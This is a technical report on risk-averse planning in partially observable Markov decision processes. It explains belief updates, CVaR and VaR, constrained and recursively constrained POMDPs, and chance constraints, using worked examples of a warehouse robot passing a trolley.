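# Risk-averse constraints on beliefs in partially observable decision problems

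## Beliefs, future observations and tail risk

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models an agent that acts repeatedly without seeing the true state of its surroundings. After each action, the hidden state changes partly at random and the agent receives a noisy observation. Roboticists use the model for navigation and target tracking, and it also fits medical diagnosis, where a doctor chooses examinations and infers the disease from the results. Since the agent cannot see the state, it plans with a *belief*, which is a probability distribution over the states it may be in, given all its past actions and observations.

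Most POMDP planners minimise expected cost. This is a sensible default, but it can be dangerous because the average can stay low even when a noticeable share of the belief is on states where the next action ends in a crash. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) starts from this problem, as does much other work on risk-averse planning. The usual remedy is to measure the bad end of a distribution separately, most often with Conditional Value at Risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. A designer can minimise CVaR or set an upper limit on it, but must first decide which distribution to apply it to. A POMDP contains several, so methods that all use CVaR can differ a great deal.

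For example, a warehouse robot has to drive past a trolley. The trolley is either against the wall, out of the way, or partly in the robot's lane. Its wheels are loose, so it may roll between these positions, and the robot's range sensor is often wrong.

### The hidden state and the belief update

A finite-horizon POMDP is a tuple $(S, A, Z, T, O, c, \gamma, L, b_0)$, where $S$, $A$ and $Z$ are the sets of states, actions and observations. The transition model $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ changes state $s$ to state $s'$, and the observation model $O(z \mid s')$ is the probability of observation $z$ when the new state is $s'$. The cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is $c(s,a)$. The discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, shrinks later costs, $L$ is the number of steps the agent plans ahead, and $b_0$ is its initial belief. Many authors maximise rewards instead of minimising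 costs, which is equivalent after a change of sign.

After action $a$ and observation $z$, Bayes' rule turns the belief $b$ into the posterior belief

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(z \mid s')\,\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}{P(z \mid b,a)}.$$

The sum in the numerator is the predicted probability of state $s'$ after the action, before any new observation. Multiplying by $O(z \mid s')$ gives more weight to states in which $z$ is more likely. The denominator is the numerator summed over all $s'$. It makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it is also the probability of receiving observation $z$.

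Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that the trolley is in its lane. While the robot creeps forward one metre, the trolley stays where it is with probability 0.9 and rolls to the other place with probability 0.1. The predicted probability that the trolley is in the lane is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The sensor then returns "blocked", a reading it gives with probability 0.8 when the trolley is in the lane and 0.2 when it is not.

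| Trolley | Belief before | After the move | Chance of "blocked" | Product | Posterior belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the lane | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.8 | 0.208 | 0.584 |
| Against the wall | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.2 | 0.148 | 0.416 |

The products sum to 0.356, and dividing each product by that sum gives the last column. One reading from a sensor that is right four times in five raises the probability of an obstacle from 26% to 58%. This is well short of 80% because the obstacle was unlikely to begin with. If the sensor had returned "free", the probability of an obstacle would have been 0.052 / 0.644, or about 8%.

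### The belief as a state, the belief tree and particles

The belief summarizes the whole history of actions and observations, and the agent knows it exactly, so the agent can treat the belief as its state. This turns the POMDP into a fully observed Markov decision process whose states are beliefs, called the *belief MDP*. From belief $b$, action $a$ leads to the posterior belief for observation $z$, written $b^{a,z}$, with probability $P(z \mid b,a)$. If several observations lead to the same posterior, their probabilities add. In the example, the robot moves from a belief of 0.20 to 0.584 with probability 0.356 and to 0.081 with probability 0.644.

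The benefit of the recasting is that results about ordinary Markov decision processes carry over. Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, mention one of them: some deterministic policy, a fixed rule from beliefs to actions, is optimal. The drawback is that there are infinitely many beliefs even when there are only two states, since any number from 0 to 1 is a possible probability of "in the lane". The best achievable expected cost from belief $b$ with $n$ steps left obeys the recursion

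$$V_n(b) = \min_{a}\Big[\,c(b,a) + \gamma \sum_{z} P(z \mid b,a)\, V_{n-1}(b^{a,z})\Big],$$

with $V_0 = 0$. Here $c(b,a)$ is the cost of action $a$ at belief $b$, ordinarily the average of $c(s,a)$ over the states in the belief.

An online planner, which replans from the current belief at each step, approximates this recursion by building a *belief tree*. The root is the current belief. Each action adds a branch, and each possible observation after that action adds a further branch leading to a posterior belief, which branches in the same way. A path from the root to a leaf is one possible sequence of future beliefs. With $|A|$ actions and $m$ sampled observations per action, the tree has $(|A|m)^L$ beliefs at depth $L$.

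Real problems rarely have only two possible states. The trolley's position and angle, for example, vary continuously. In such cases planners usually store a *particle belief*, a finite set of sample states $s_1, \dots, s_N$ with weights $w_1, \dots, w_N$ that sum to 1. A particle filter updates this belief in the same two steps as Bayes' rule. It first draws a new state for each particle from the transition model. It then multiplies each weight by the probability of the actual observation given that particle's new state, and rescales the weights. Many filters also resample, copying particles with large weights and dropping those with almost no weight.

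Because the filter draws random numbers, running it twice on the same belief, action and observation gives different sets of particles. Zhitnikov and Indelman stress this in *Simplified Risk-aware Decision Making with Belief-dependent Rewards in Partially Observable Domains* (2023), and point out that planners ordinarily run the update once and treat the result as exact. Strictly, then, a planner that uses particles solves a slightly different problem from the original POMDP. Pariente and Indelman work with an explicit version of that problem, the *particle belief MDP*, whose states are the weighted particle sets. A guarantee for a planner on the particle problem needs a further argument before it applies to the original POMDP.

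### Rewards that depend on the whole belief

In a standard POMDP the reward for a belief is just the average reward of its states:

$$\rho(b,a) = \sum_{s} b(s)\, r(s,a).$$

Some sensible objectives do not have this form. Suppose a designer wants the robot to find out where the trolley is, and so assigns a reward of 1 to certainty and 0 to a fifty-fifty belief. The state rewards must then be 1 both when the trolley is in the lane and when it is against the wall, so their average under the fifty-fifty belief is also 1 rather than 0. No choice of state rewards avoids this, because the average is linear in the belief.

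Araya-López and colleagues responded with the *ρ-POMDP*, which keeps the states, observations and transitions of a POMDP but allows the reward $\rho(b,a)$ to be a function of the belief directly. Their leading case is negative entropy,

$$\rho(b) = \log_2 |S| + \sum_s b(s)\log_2 b(s),$$

which is largest when the agent is certain and zero when all states are equally likely. For the trolley, this reward is 0.17 at the predicted belief of 0.26. A "blocked" reading brings it down to 0.02, since the robot is now close to fifty-fifty, and a "free" reading lifts it to 0.60. Weighted by their probabilities, the two readings give 0.39. So looking pays on average, even though one of the two possible readings leaves the robot less certain than before.

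Araya-López and colleagues defend rewarding information itself against the objection that information is only a means, so a well-posed problem should reward what the agent does with it. Diagnosis can work that way, with a reward for a correct final guess. They answer that in practice, the designer of a surveillance or exploration task has often separated gathering information from using it, and does not yet know how it will be used. They also point out that an agent can locate a hidden object without ever seeing it, by ruling out every other place, and that a reward on the current state and action cannot capture this.

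The objection has less force for risk, because a designer who cares about the worst part of a belief is not asking for information. Such a designer can still use this work's *belief-dependent operators*, functions φ that assign a number to a whole belief and need not be averages over its states. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, use such operators in constraints as well as in rewards, with CVaR among their examples. They also let the reward depend on two successive beliefs, as information gain (the fall in entropy from one belief to the next) requires. Exact solvers can handle convex rewards with limited changes, and *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) supplied tree-search methods for ρ-POMDPs.

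### Two layers of uncertainty

The recursion for $V_n(b)$ contains two averages. The one inside $c(b,a)$ is over the states in the current belief and accounts for uncertainty about where the trolley is now. The other, the sum over observations, is over the possible next posterior beliefs and accounts for uncertainty about what the robot will believe after the next reading. Pariente and Indelman call these state uncertainty and trajectory uncertainty, and include the sequence of future costs in the second.

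How much of the total uncertainty falls in each layer depends on the sensor. If the predicted probability stays at 0.26 but the robot has a broken sensor whose readings are unrelated to the trolley, its next belief will be 0.26 whatever the reading. The robot can then predict its future belief exactly but learns nothing about the trolley. With a perfect sensor, the next belief will be 1 with probability 0.26 and 0 with probability 0.74, so all the uncertainty is about which belief the robot will hold, and none remains within that belief. The original sensor lies between these extremes and leads to a belief of either 0.584 or 0.081.

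In all three cases the *average* of the next beliefs is 0.26. Under Bayes' rule, posterior beliefs weighted by the probabilities of the observations that produce them always average to the prediction. If the robot drives on regardless and a collision costs 100, its expected cost is 26 with any of the sensors. (In practice, a good sensor lowers expected cost because the robot can stop when it learns that the lane is blocked.) The distinction between the layers does not affect expected cost because an average of averages is again an average, but tail measures do not combine in this way. A planner that applies CVaR over states will therefore judge the broken and perfect sensors differently from a planner that applies it over future beliefs.

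Each future belief in the tree has its own distribution over possible states, so a limit on "the risk three steps from now" is ambiguous unless the designer specifies whether it applies within each belief at that depth, across those beliefs, or to the pooled states of all of them.

### Value at Risk and Conditional Value at Risk

Let $X$ be a random cost with distribution function $F(x) = P(X \le x)$, and let α be the tail fraction, say 0.2. Value at Risk (VaR) is the cost threshold that separates the worst fraction α of outcomes from the rest:

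$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X) = \min\{x : F(x) \ge 1-\alpha\}.$$

The constraint $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X) \le x$ holds exactly when the probability of a cost above $x$ is at most α. CVaR is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. When $X$ has a continuous distribution, CVaR equals the expected cost given that the cost exceeds VaR.

Suppose the robot represents the trolley's position by ten equally weighted particles, and the cost of driving past at normal speed, particle by particle, is

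0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 10, 30, 50.

The expected cost is 10. For α = 0.2, the worst fifth of the belief is the last two particles, so CVaR is (30 + 50) / 2 = 40. VaR is 10, because eight of the ten particles cost 10 or less. When α = 1, the tail is the whole distribution and CVaR equals the expected cost. For any α of 0.1 or below, CVaR equals the worst particle's cost, 50.

Calculating CVaR takes more care when α does not correspond to a whole number of particles. At α = 0.25 the tail contains 2.5 particles, so CVaR counts the particles at 50 and 30 in full and the one at 10 by half, which gives (50 + 30 + 5) / 2.5 = 34. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, warn that CVaR in such cases is not the average of the outcomes beyond VaR, contrary to what many people assume. Here VaR is 10. The particles strictly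 above it average 40 and those at or above it average 30, so neither average equals the CVaR of 34.

A formula due to Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, avoids the bookkeeping:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_{w}\Big\{\,w + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(X-w)^+\big]\Big\}, \qquad (y)^+ = \max(y,0).$$

The number $w$ is a trial threshold. The expression is the sum of $w$ and 1/α times the average excess of the cost over $w$. Raising $w$ slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second by $P(X > w)/\alpha$ times that amount. The two effects balance where $P(X > w) = \alpha$, which is at VaR. One minimisation therefore gives both quantities, and there is no need to find VaR first.

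On the ten particles with α = 0.2, a trial threshold of 0 gives 0 + 10/0.2 = 50. A threshold of 4 gives 43, and a threshold of 10 gives 10 + (0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 40)/0.2 = 40. The value stays at 40 up to a threshold of 30, then rises to 50 at a threshold of 50. The minimum, 40, is the CVaR already found by hand. With unequal weights, only the expectation changes, becoming a weighted sum over the particles.

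Two definitions of VaR in the literature give different values on the flat stretch from 10 to 30. Zhitnikov and Indelman take its lower end, as above, while Pariente and Indelman take the smallest $x$ with $F(x) > 1-\alpha$, which here is 30. CVaR from the minimisation formula is 40 in either case. The shortcut "average of everything at or above VaR" depends on the definition, giving 30 with the lower and 40 with the upper. Rockafellar and Uryasev had assumed continuous distributions and left jumps to a later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*. That extension matters for planning because a particle belief consists entirely of jumps.

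Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that when the cost depends on a decision, one can minimise the expression in braces over the decision and $w$ together, and that with sampled outcomes this minimisation often becomes a linear programme. For a fixed $w$, the expression is also linear in the probabilities of the states. CVaR as a function of the belief is therefore a minimum of linear functions, so it is concave, and its negative is a convex reward of the kind that Araya-López and colleagues studied.

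The case for CVaR over VaR rests largely on its sensitivity to how severe the worst outcomes are. Raising the worst particle's cost from 50 to 500 leaves VaR at α = 0.2 unchanged at 10 but increases CVaR from 40 to 265. Sarykalin and colleagues caution that this sensitivity is not purely an advantage. If the extreme tail is poorly modeled, VaR gives more stable estimates because it disregards the tail, and CVaR may perform worse on new data. This caution applies to particle beliefs, since only two particles out of ten determine the CVaR at α = 0.2. If the filter happens to place no particle where the trolley would do real damage, the CVaR will omit that cost.

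The meaning of α varies between papers. In this report it is always the tail fraction, so a smaller α means more risk aversion. Rockafellar and Uryasev write the confidence level as β, with typical values of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, so their 1 − β is our α. Sarykalin and colleagues use α for the confidence level, so their α = 0.95 is a tail fraction of 0.05. Pariente and Indelman call α a "confidence level" but use it as the tail fraction in their formulas.

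### Coherent risk measures

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk ought to have, and named the measures that satisfy them *coherent*. For a measure $R$ applied to random costs, the properties are:

- *Monotonicity:* if $X$ never costs more than $Y$, then $R(X) \le R(Y)$.
- *Translation:* adding a known cost $m$ adds exactly that much risk, $R(X+m) = R(X)+m$.
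- *Positive homogeneity:* $R(\lambda X) = \lambda R(X)$ for every $\lambda > 0$, so a change of currency does not alter any comparison.
- *Subadditivity:* $R(X+Y) \le R(X)+R(Y)$.

Many papers list convexity instead of subadditivity; the two are equivalent given positive homogeneity. *Risk-Averse Planning Under Uncertainty* (Ahmadi, Ono and colleagues, 2019) applies coherent measures to the next belief in a POMDP. It lists the translation property as "time consistency", but also uses that phrase in its more common sense of agreement between present and future rankings of plans.

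VaR has the first three properties but fails subadditivity, as an example with ten particles shows. The robot passes two trolleys, A and B. It hits A in particle 9, B in particle 10, and nothing in the other eight. Each collision has a cost of 100. At α = 0.15, the VaR for trolley A alone is 0, because nine of the ten particles have no cost from A, which is more than the 85% required. The same is true of B. But only eight of the ten particles have zero total cost, so the VaR of the total is 100, which is more than the sum of the two separate VaRs.

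This is a practical problem for anyone who checks hazards one at a time. A robot could pass a VaR test for every obstacle in a building and still fail the test for the whole building, because each collision alone is just rare enough to lie beyond the VaR threshold. With CVaR, each trolley alone scores 0.1 × 100 / 0.15 ≈ 67 and the pair scores 100, which is below the sum of 133. If each hazard stays within its own CVaR limit, the CVaR of the total loss stays within the sum of the limits. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* shows that CVaR is coherent for discrete distributions too, so this property also holds when particles represent the belief.

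Not everyone accepts subadditivity as a requirement. Rau-Bredow (2019), in *Bigger Is Not Always Safer*, argues that a merger of two banks can create risk that neither bank carried before, and traces the effects on depositors, creditors and owners. This is a serious objection in finance, where a merger changes who bears a loss. It applies less clearly when one robot adds up the costs of two collisions on the same drive, so subadditivity looks like a reasonable requirement there.

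## Limiting the expected cumulative cost

The standard way to add a safety limit to a POMDP is to keep two totals: a reward that the agent maximises and a cost that it must keep within a budget. The result is a *constrained POMDP*. Each action in state $s$ now earns a reward $r(s,a)$ as well as incurring a cost $c(s,a)$, and $r(b,a)$, like $c(b,a)$, is an average over the belief. With a budget $\hat c$, the agent looks for a policy π that solves

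$$\max_\pi V_R^\pi(b_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_C^\pi(b_0)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c(b_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,b_0\Big]\le \hat c,$$

where $V_R^\pi$ is the same sum with rewards in place of costs.

A designer could instead subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and solve an ordinary POMDP. For the warehouse robot, that means deciding in advance how many deliveries are worth one scraped trolley. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) points out that such weights have no simple relationship to the limits they produce, and that stating the limits is often much easier. An expected budget also suits many costs well. If the robot makes the same drive a thousand times a month, its total energy use will be close to a thousand times the expected amount for one drive, and it hardly matters which drives used more.

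### Occupancy measures and the price of cost

Suppose driving past the trolley has a reward of 10 and an expected cost of 2, and waiting for someone to move it has a reward of 4 and a cost of 0. If the budget is 1, only the second action stays within it. But a robot that chooses between the two by tossing a fair coin has an expected reward of 7 and an expected cost of 1, so the best policy is random.

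In a longer problem, the tool for finding such mixtures is the *occupancy measure* $y(b,a)$, the expected discounted number of times that the agent holds belief $b$ and takes action $a$. Total reward and total cost are both linear in $y$, so the planning problem becomes a linear programme:

$$\max_{y\ge 0}\ \sum_{b,a} r(b,a)\,y(b,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{b,a} c(b,a)\,y(b,a)\le\hat c,$$

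$$\sum_{a'} y(b',a')=\mathbf 1[b'=b_0]+\gamma\sum_{b,a}P(b'\mid b,a)\,y(b,a)\quad\text{for every } b'.$$

The second line requires visits to $b'$ to equal the discounted arrivals from other beliefs, plus one if the agent starts there. A solution $y$ gives a policy that takes action $a$ at belief $b$ with probability $y(b,a)/\sum_{a'}y(b,a')$. In the coin-toss example, $y$ is one half for each action.

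There can be infinitely many reachable beliefs, so solving this programme exactly is usually out of the question. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*, work with its dual instead. They attach a price λ to each unit of cost, which gives the Lagrangian

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V_R^\pi(b_0)-\lambda\big(V_C^\pi(b_0)-\hat c\big).$$

For a fixed λ, maximising this over policies means solving an ordinary POMDP with reward $r-\lambda c$, whose optimal value is $V_\lambda(b_0)$. The dual problem is to find the λ ≥ 0 that minimises $V_\lambda(b_0)+\lambda\hat c$. For the robot, this function is $\max(10-2\lambda,\,4)+\lambda$. It falls from 10 at λ = 0 to its minimum of 7 at λ = 3, then rises. This minimum equals the reward of the coin toss.

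This agreement between the two problems is called strong duality, and it follows from convexity. An agent that tosses a weighted coin once, at the start, to choose between two policies can achieve any weighted average of their costs and rewards. The achievable pairs of cost and reward therefore form a convex set, and the optimal λ is the slope of its upper edge at the budget, here 3 units of reward per unit of cost. *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (2023) proves strong duality for constrained POMDPs using a convex and compact space of policies. The argument fails without randomisation. The robot's best deterministic choice is worth only 4, while the dual value is still 7. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) shows that strong duality holds for deterministic policies in continuous problems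 under a "non-atomicity" assumption, roughly that no single state has positive probability.

Knowing the right λ is not enough to choose an action, because actions can tie. At λ = 3, driving past and waiting both score 4. A planner that just picks one of them may drive, which exceeds the budget, or wait, which leaves budget unused. It has to randomise between the tied actions in the right proportion. This is rarely necessary in large problems, because with $K$ separate budgets an optimal policy needs to randomise at no more than $K$ points.

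### Tree search with dual ascent

To find the optimal λ, Lee and colleagues prove that $V_\lambda(b_0)+\lambda\hat c$ is piecewise linear and convex in λ, and that the gap between expected cost and budget gives the direction in which to adjust λ. At λ = 1, the robot's best action is to drive, which exceeds the budget by 1, so λ should rise. At λ = 5, its best action is to wait, which is 1 under budget, so λ should fall. Alternating between solving the POMDP and adjusting λ this way, with suitably shrinking steps, converges to the optimum.

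Solving a POMDP afresh for every price would take too long, so their algorithm, CC-POMCP, does both jobs at once. It extends POMCP, a Monte Carlo tree search whose nodes are histories of actions and observations, and it needs only a simulator. Planning runs as follows:

1. Draw one state from the current belief.
2. Move down the tree. At each history $h$, take the action with the largest value of
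$$Q_R(h,a)-\lambda Q_C(h,a)+u\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(h,a)}},$$
where $Q_R$ and $Q_C$ are the average reward and cost seen so far, the $N$ terms count visits, and the constant $u$ controls how strongly the search favours actions it has seldom tried.
3. On reaching a new history, add it to the tree and finish the simulation with a simple default policy. Then update the averages along the path.
4. Raise λ if the estimated cost of the best root action exceeds $\hat c$, and lower it otherwise.
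5. When time runs out, return the best root action. If several actions are nearly tied, mix them so that the expected cost meets the budget.

The search keeps λ between zero and an upper bound. That bound exists if some policy stays below the budget by a margin (Slater's condition), and it grows as the margin shrinks.

The plain method fails in continuous spaces because almost every simulated observation is new and the search never returns to a node. In 2023, Arec Jamgochian and two co-authors addressed this with CPOMCPOW, which limits the number of branches at each node according to how often the search has visited it (Stocco, Chundi and colleagues, *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent*, 2024).

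These planners can handle very large problems. On a Mars-rover benchmark with 7.4 million states and a budget of 1, CC-POMCP had an average cost of 0.69. In a version of the video game Pong where moving the paddle away from the centre incurs a cost, its cost was 99.88 with a budget of 100 and 49.95 with a budget of 50. It exceeded a budget of 20, with a cost of 25.36.

The search can exceed the budget like this because λ only penalizes cost and does not rule out any action. If λ is too low when time runs out, the chosen action can exceed the budget. The cost estimates have also not converged by then. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, point out that CC-POMCP and CPOMCPOW satisfy the constraint only in the limit of infinite time. For efficiency, both change λ after a single simulation instead of letting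 the search converge for each value of λ. A large λ also increases the variance of $r-\lambda c$, so a good estimate needs more simulations. Lee and colleagues' own convergence theorem is asymptotic and covers a version that resets the tree after each change of λ.

CC-POMCP can also be too cautious. In *Threshold UCT*, Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024) ran it on a fully observed simulation of Manhattan traffic, in which an agent accepts maintenance jobs and incurs a cost if it arrives late. CC-POMCP kept to the budget by turning down almost every job, and earned as little as a tenth of the reward that their own planner, Threshold UCT, did. Threshold UCT stores the whole trade-off curve between cost and reward at each node instead of a single weight on cost. When the budget falls between two points on the curve, it chooses randomly between the two corresponding actions, with probabilities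 set to use the full budget. Its guarantee is also asymptotic.

Stocco and colleagues attribute part of the problem to using one λ for the entire tree. In their example, the best plan starts with a step that can lead to either of two high-reward outcomes, only one of which is within budget. A low λ steers the search to the outcome that exceeds the budget, while a high λ makes it avoid the first step and choose a safe outcome with little reward. They therefore give each history its own λ and its own remaining budget. On a constrained version of the Tiger problem, where an agent listens at two doors to work out which one hides a tiger, this reduced the share of runs that ended over budget from 59% to 27%, but it also lowered the average reward from −4.83 to −16.17. On a navigation task, the share fell from 10% to 2% with little loss of reward, but on a carbon-storage task with a budget of zero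 it did not improve.

Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, have since given the first finite-time bounds on both lost reward and the amount by which costs exceed the budget for an agent that must learn the model. Their agent remembers only a fixed window of recent actions and observations. If old information fades from the belief quickly enough, the error from forgetting shrinks geometrically as the window gets longer, and a designer can lower the budget by that error as a safety margin. The bounds apply to averages over the course of learning, so an individual policy may still exceed the budget.

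### Two averages

The Tiger result has an odd feature. The budget was 0.9 and the original planner's average cost was 0.66, so it satisfied the constraint comfortably while 59% of its runs went over. Nothing went wrong here. The constraint limits an average, taken over both of the layers of uncertainty described earlier:

$$V_C^\pi(b_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{observations}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_s b_t(s)\,c(s,a_t)\Big].$$

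Averaging over states removes information about how widely the costs within a belief vary. The ten particles used earlier have costs from 0 to 50, with an average of 10. A belief in which every particle has a cost of 10 has the same average, so the expected-cost constraint does not distinguish between the two beliefs, even though only the first includes a serious collision.

Averaging over future observations lets low-cost sequences offset high-cost ones. Because the constraint applies to a sum over time, low costs early in a sequence can also offset high costs later. This flexibility is useful when the cost measures energy or wear. It is harder to justify when the agent can tell, partway through, that it is in one of the high-cost cases.

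### A plan that is feasible only at the root

Suppose the robot can drive up to the trolley and take a reading, which is equally likely to be "free" or "blocked". Driving up and taking the reading cost nothing. If the reading is "free", driving past is worth 10 and costs nothing. If it is "blocked", the robot faces the earlier choice between driving past, worth 10 at an expected cost of 2, and waiting, worth 4 at no cost. Instead of driving up to the trolley, the robot could take another aisle, which is worth 9 and costs nothing. The budget is 1, and there is no discounting.

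The optimal plan is to drive past, whatever the reading. Its reward is 10 and its expected cost is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, so it is feasible. Yet half the time, the reading raises the expected cost to 2, twice the budget, and the robot carries on even though it could wait. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, call this "stochastic self-destruction". In their example, a rover enters a tunnel after its sensor has indicated rocks, at an expected cost of 8 under a budget of 5. The constraint allows this because the tunnel looks clear often enough to keep the average within budget. They stress that the fault lies in the problem formulation, not the solver, since an exact solution behaves this way.

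Replanning does not fix this problem. If the robot replans after "blocked" with a budget of 1, its best option is the coin toss, which has an average reward of 7. It then drops the plan that led it to approach the trolley in the first place. Its overall average reward is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.5, which is less than the 9 it could have got from the other aisle.

The algorithm must also set a new budget after each outcome. The original plan assigned a cost of 0 to the "free" branch and 2 to the "blocked" one. Lee and colleagues note that the correct new budget is the planned cost at the new belief, but their algorithm subtracts only the costs of actions, which leaves 1 in either case. Kurečka and colleagues show that ignoring the outcome can break the original constraint. If waiting were impossible, the robot would have to spend 2 after "blocked" and could spend up to 1 on something else after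 "free", for an average of 1.5. Threshold UCT instead sets the new budget to 0 after "free" and 2 after "blocked". This keeps later decisions consistent with the root plan, including its decision to drive at a trolley that is probably in the way.

### Recursive constraints

Ho and colleagues change the plan instead. Their recursively constrained POMDP requires

$$W(h_t)+\gamma^t\,V_C^\pi(b_t)\le\hat c$$

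after *every* history $h_t$ that the policy can reach, where $W(h_t)$ is the expected cost incurred so far. An equivalent way to put this is that the agent carries a remaining budget $d$, starting at $\hat c$ and updated by $d_{t+1}=(d_t-c(b_t,a_t))/\gamma$, and must always keep its expected future cost below it. The remaining budget does not depend on the observation, so a lucky reading in one branch cannot fund a cost in another.

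In the example, the robot reaches "blocked" with its budget of 1 intact, so it may not drive past at a cost of 2. It also may not toss a coin to decide. The toss has an expected cost of 1, but if it comes up "drive", the next history already contains a cost of 2 and breaks the constraint. This argument is the core of Ho and colleagues' proof that some deterministic policy is always optimal in these problems, provided that at least one policy satisfies the constraints. They also prove that, once the state includes the remaining budget, the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from wherever the agent ends up. In the example, the best admissible plan is to take the other aisle for a reward of 9, one less than under the looser constraint.

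Ho and colleagues wrote ARCS to solve such problems. It builds a tree of histories, discards actions that are certain to break a constraint, and follows a minimum-cost policy beyond the edge of the tree. If it terminates, any policy it returns satisfies all the constraints and is within a chosen error of the best. It never terminates on some problems, because confirming that a policy satisfies the constraints may require an infinitely deep tree.

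The table below compares ARCS with CGCP, a solver for ordinary constrained POMDPs, and with a version of CGCP that replans at every step. Each cell gives the share of runs in which the remaining budget became negative, followed by the average reward.

| Problem | Budget | CGCP | CGCP with replanning | ARCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-tunnel example | 5 | 51%, 12.00 | 0%, 6.12 | 0%, 10.00 |
| Tiger | 3 | 75%, −1.69 | 14%, −2.98 | 0%, −5.75 |
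| RockSample (4,4) | 1 | 51%, 10.43 | 78%, 1.68 | 0%, 6.52 |
| RockSample (5,7) | 1 | 41%, 11.98 | 18%, 9.64 | 0%, 11.77 |
| Tunnels | 1 | 50%, 1.61 | 31%, 1.22 | 0%, 1.03 |

The zeros in the last column are less impressive than they look, since CGCP was never meant to satisfy the recursive constraint. But the table does show that self-destruction is common in ordinary benchmarks. The reward lost by avoiding it varies a lot, with a loss of about 2% on the larger RockSample problem and more than a third on Tunnels. The replanning column supports the argument about inconsistency. Replanning lowered CGCP's reward on all five problems, and on three of them CGCP then earned less than ARCS. On Tiger and Tunnels, it still earned more than ARCS, but with violations.

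*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) studies a similar constraint for fully observed problems. It limits the expected future cost after every reachable history, with a threshold that depends on the current state and not on past costs. Memory matters here as well. Suppose a robot can reach the same junction from a zone with a threshold of 0 or from one with a threshold of 1, and a rewarding action at the junction costs 1. A memoryless policy, which depends only on the current state, must always give up the action to respect the threshold of 0, while a policy with memory can take it when the robot came from the second zone. Finding even an approximately optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard, but an algorithm can compute the actions of a near-optimal policy with memory in polynomial time if the policy may exceed each limit slightly. The algorithm stores a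 set of achievable reward and cost pairs for every state, so it does not carry over directly to a POMDP with infinitely many beliefs.

### Costs that count failures or depend on the whole belief

Recursive constraints address the averaging over observations but still average over states. $W(h_t)$ counts each action's expected cost under the belief the agent held when it acted, so a one-in-ten chance of a collision costing 10 counts as 1, the same as a certain scrape costing 1.

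A designer can avoid some of these problems by choosing a different cost. If the cost is 1 when the robot enters an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, and the run ends at the first failure, the expected total cost without discounting equals the probability of failure. One of Kurečka and colleagues' benchmarks uses this kind of cost, with traps that can destroy the agent at a cost of 1. If the run continues after a failure, the expected total is the expected number of unsafe steps. This is at least as large as the probability of one or more failures, so a budget of 0.05 still keeps that probability to 5% or less. Chance constraints limit the probability directly. Discounting weakens the link between expected cost and failure probability because later failures count for less.

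The cost can also be a nonlinear function of the belief. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024) discuss averaged constraints on belief-dependent operators such as information gain, and recommend VaR and CVaR of the distance to safe space as measures of how far into an obstacle the robot might go. The linear programme above does not change, since $c(b,a)$ enters it only as a coefficient for each belief and action. However, CC-POMCP's search simulates one state at a time, and computing CVaR requires a distribution over states, so the planner must carry a particle belief down the tree.

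With CVaR at α = 0.2 as the cost, the ten-particle belief scores 40 and the belief whose particles all cost 10 scores 10, so the constraint now distinguishes them. However, it still averages over observations. With a limit of 20, it allows a future belief that scores 40 if the only other possible belief is equally likely and scores 0.

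## Limiting the probability of failure

A *chance constraint* limits the probability of failure instead of an average cost. The designer names a set $U$ of unsafe states, such as those in which the robot is touching a trolley, and the highest acceptable probability Δ of ever entering it. A *chance-constrained POMDP* then asks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi V_R^\pi(b_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P_\pi\big(s_t\in U\ \text{for some } t\le L\,\big|\,b_0\big)\le\Delta.$$

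A single failure at any step counts in full, with no discount.

Many safety requirements are already written as limits on the probability of failure. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists limits on the chance of bankruptcy, a blackout and a medical emergency. Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024) note in *ConstrainedZero* that aviation specifications often include a target failure probability. If the requirement is at most one collision in a million flights, the designer can set the limit Δ to one in a million and doesn't have to tune a penalty for collisions.

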